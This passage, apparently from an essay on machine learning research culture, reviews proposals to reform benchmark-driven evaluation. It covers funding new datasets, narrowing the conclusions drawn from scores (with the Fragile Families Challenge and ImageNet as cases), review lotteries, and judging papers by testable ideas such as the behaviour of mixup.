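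More datasets may not help much by themselves, since thousands already go almost unused. A prize for building a new dataset does not make reviewers recognise it, nor does it produce scores for competing methods. Paying someone to run the leading methods on the dataset would at least give the next author who uses it scores to compare against.

Whoever pays for new datasets also decides which gaps to fill. A health ministry, an army and an advertising company would each commission different data, so new funding could broaden what researchers study or simply add another sponsor's priorities.

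### Stating what a score is supposed to show

Freiesleben and Zezulka propose changing how people draw conclusions from benchmark scores, rather than changing the benchmarks themselves. They adapt a procedure from educational testing. A researcher states the precise conclusion she wants to draw from a score, then lists the conditions under which it would follow. She gathers evidence for and against each condition, then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

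They try this on the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest to predict outcomes for American 15-year-olds, including school grades and family hardship. The organisers had surveyed more than 4,200 families over 15 years and received 160 models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a layoff. These low scores do not by themselves show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

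That conclusion holds only if the models were varied enough, there was enough data and the survey covered the important facts. The models were varied, but the data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 pieces of information on each, which makes patterns hard to find. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the children and their families learned of influences the survey had missed, such as one child's strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore claim only that predictions from the data usually available will very likely be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups.

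They treat ImageNet the same way. The evidence supports using it to rank methods for classifying images, but not treating its error rates as error rates for image classification in general.

These examples show that the procedure can correct an overstated conclusion, but not that it changes which work the field rewards. A paper could state its assumptions carefully and still be accepted because of a record score. The people who use a benchmark also often lack the information to check the conditions, because they usually didn't build it.

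The procedure makes value judgments explicit but doesn't remove them. Someone still has to decide which other datasets are relevant and how much evidence is enough. Wrongly concluding that life outcomes are unpredictable might discourage useful social programmes, and the opposite mistake might waste public money on bad forecasts. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that researchers must weigh these risks against each other, as Richard Rudner argued earlier about drug safety.

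### Room for work without comparable scores

Lotfi and colleagues want to change what gets published. A conference could judge submissions under two schemes at once, one that rewards novelty and one that rewards benchmark results, and accept the best papers from each. It could also treat sharp disagreement among reviewers as a reason to look more closely at a paper, and choose by lottery among papers of nearly equal merit.

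The lottery is more sensible than it sounds. Busy reviewers tend to rely on whatever is easiest to check, which is often the benchmark score. If they all take this shortcut, they make the same mistakes, and adding another reviewer does not help. Choosing at random among papers that pass a basic standard at least stops the shortcut from deciding every close case.

Some venues already work partly along these lines. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* does not require submissions to beat a benchmark, and ICML has a track for position papers, where Lotfi and colleagues published their argument. Its publication there shows that the field will publish its critics, but not that a neglected method has survived because of such a venue. Lotfi and colleagues give no figures on what became of the work these venues accepted.

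Without scores, reviewers must rely more on their own judgment of what is interesting, as they did before benchmarks. Edward Feigenbaum recalled that outsiders in that period thought DARPA funding depended on belonging to an "in" group, which meant having studied under one of a few famous researchers. To avoid sheltering poor work, Lotfi and colleagues propose supporting ideas for a limited time and then checking the results. Whoever runs the check will need a standard of success and will have to decide how many years to give each idea.

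### Judging papers by their ideas

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should Be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, proposes a different way to judge a paper. Researchers would state an idea about how learning systems behave, derive a "signature" (a pattern that should appear if the idea is right), and design an experiment to look for it. The paper would succeed if the experiment found the pattern or clearly failed to find it, regardless of accuracy.

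One of Diaz-Rodriguez's examples is mixup, a technique that trains a network on blends of two examples and their labels to make it behave smoothly between examples. If this works, gradually turning one picture into another should change the network's output roughly in a straight line, which anyone with a modest computer can check. The reform would therefore reduce the advantage of expensive experiments, and he says fairness to poorer laboratories is one of his reasons.

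Mixup and his other real cases come from well-known papers that succeeded under the present system. They show that researchers can do this kind of work and that reviewers sometimes accept it. His full demonstration is a hypothetical study of whether longer prompts keep language models closer to their topic, with invented results and reviewer objections. It explains the proposal well but provides no evidence that reviewers who followed it would choose better papers.

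One advantage of a benchmark over a tailored experiment is that the competitor did not design it. Researchers who build their own test can adjust it, even unconsciously, until the expected pattern appears. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that such researchers should specify the pattern precisely and include a control case in which it should be absent. It would also help to fix the rules before seeing any results, as Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt did when they tuned the networks for ImageNot.

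The proposal also makes a value choice by ranking explanation above performance. A hospital that needs a reliable program for reading scans may reasonably prefer an unexplained gain in accuracy to a clear account of why a weaker program works. Diaz-Rodriguez answers that, in the long run, even engineering depends on understanding mechanisms. That may be true of engineering in general, but deep learning has progressed rapidly for more than a decade with very little theory to explain it.
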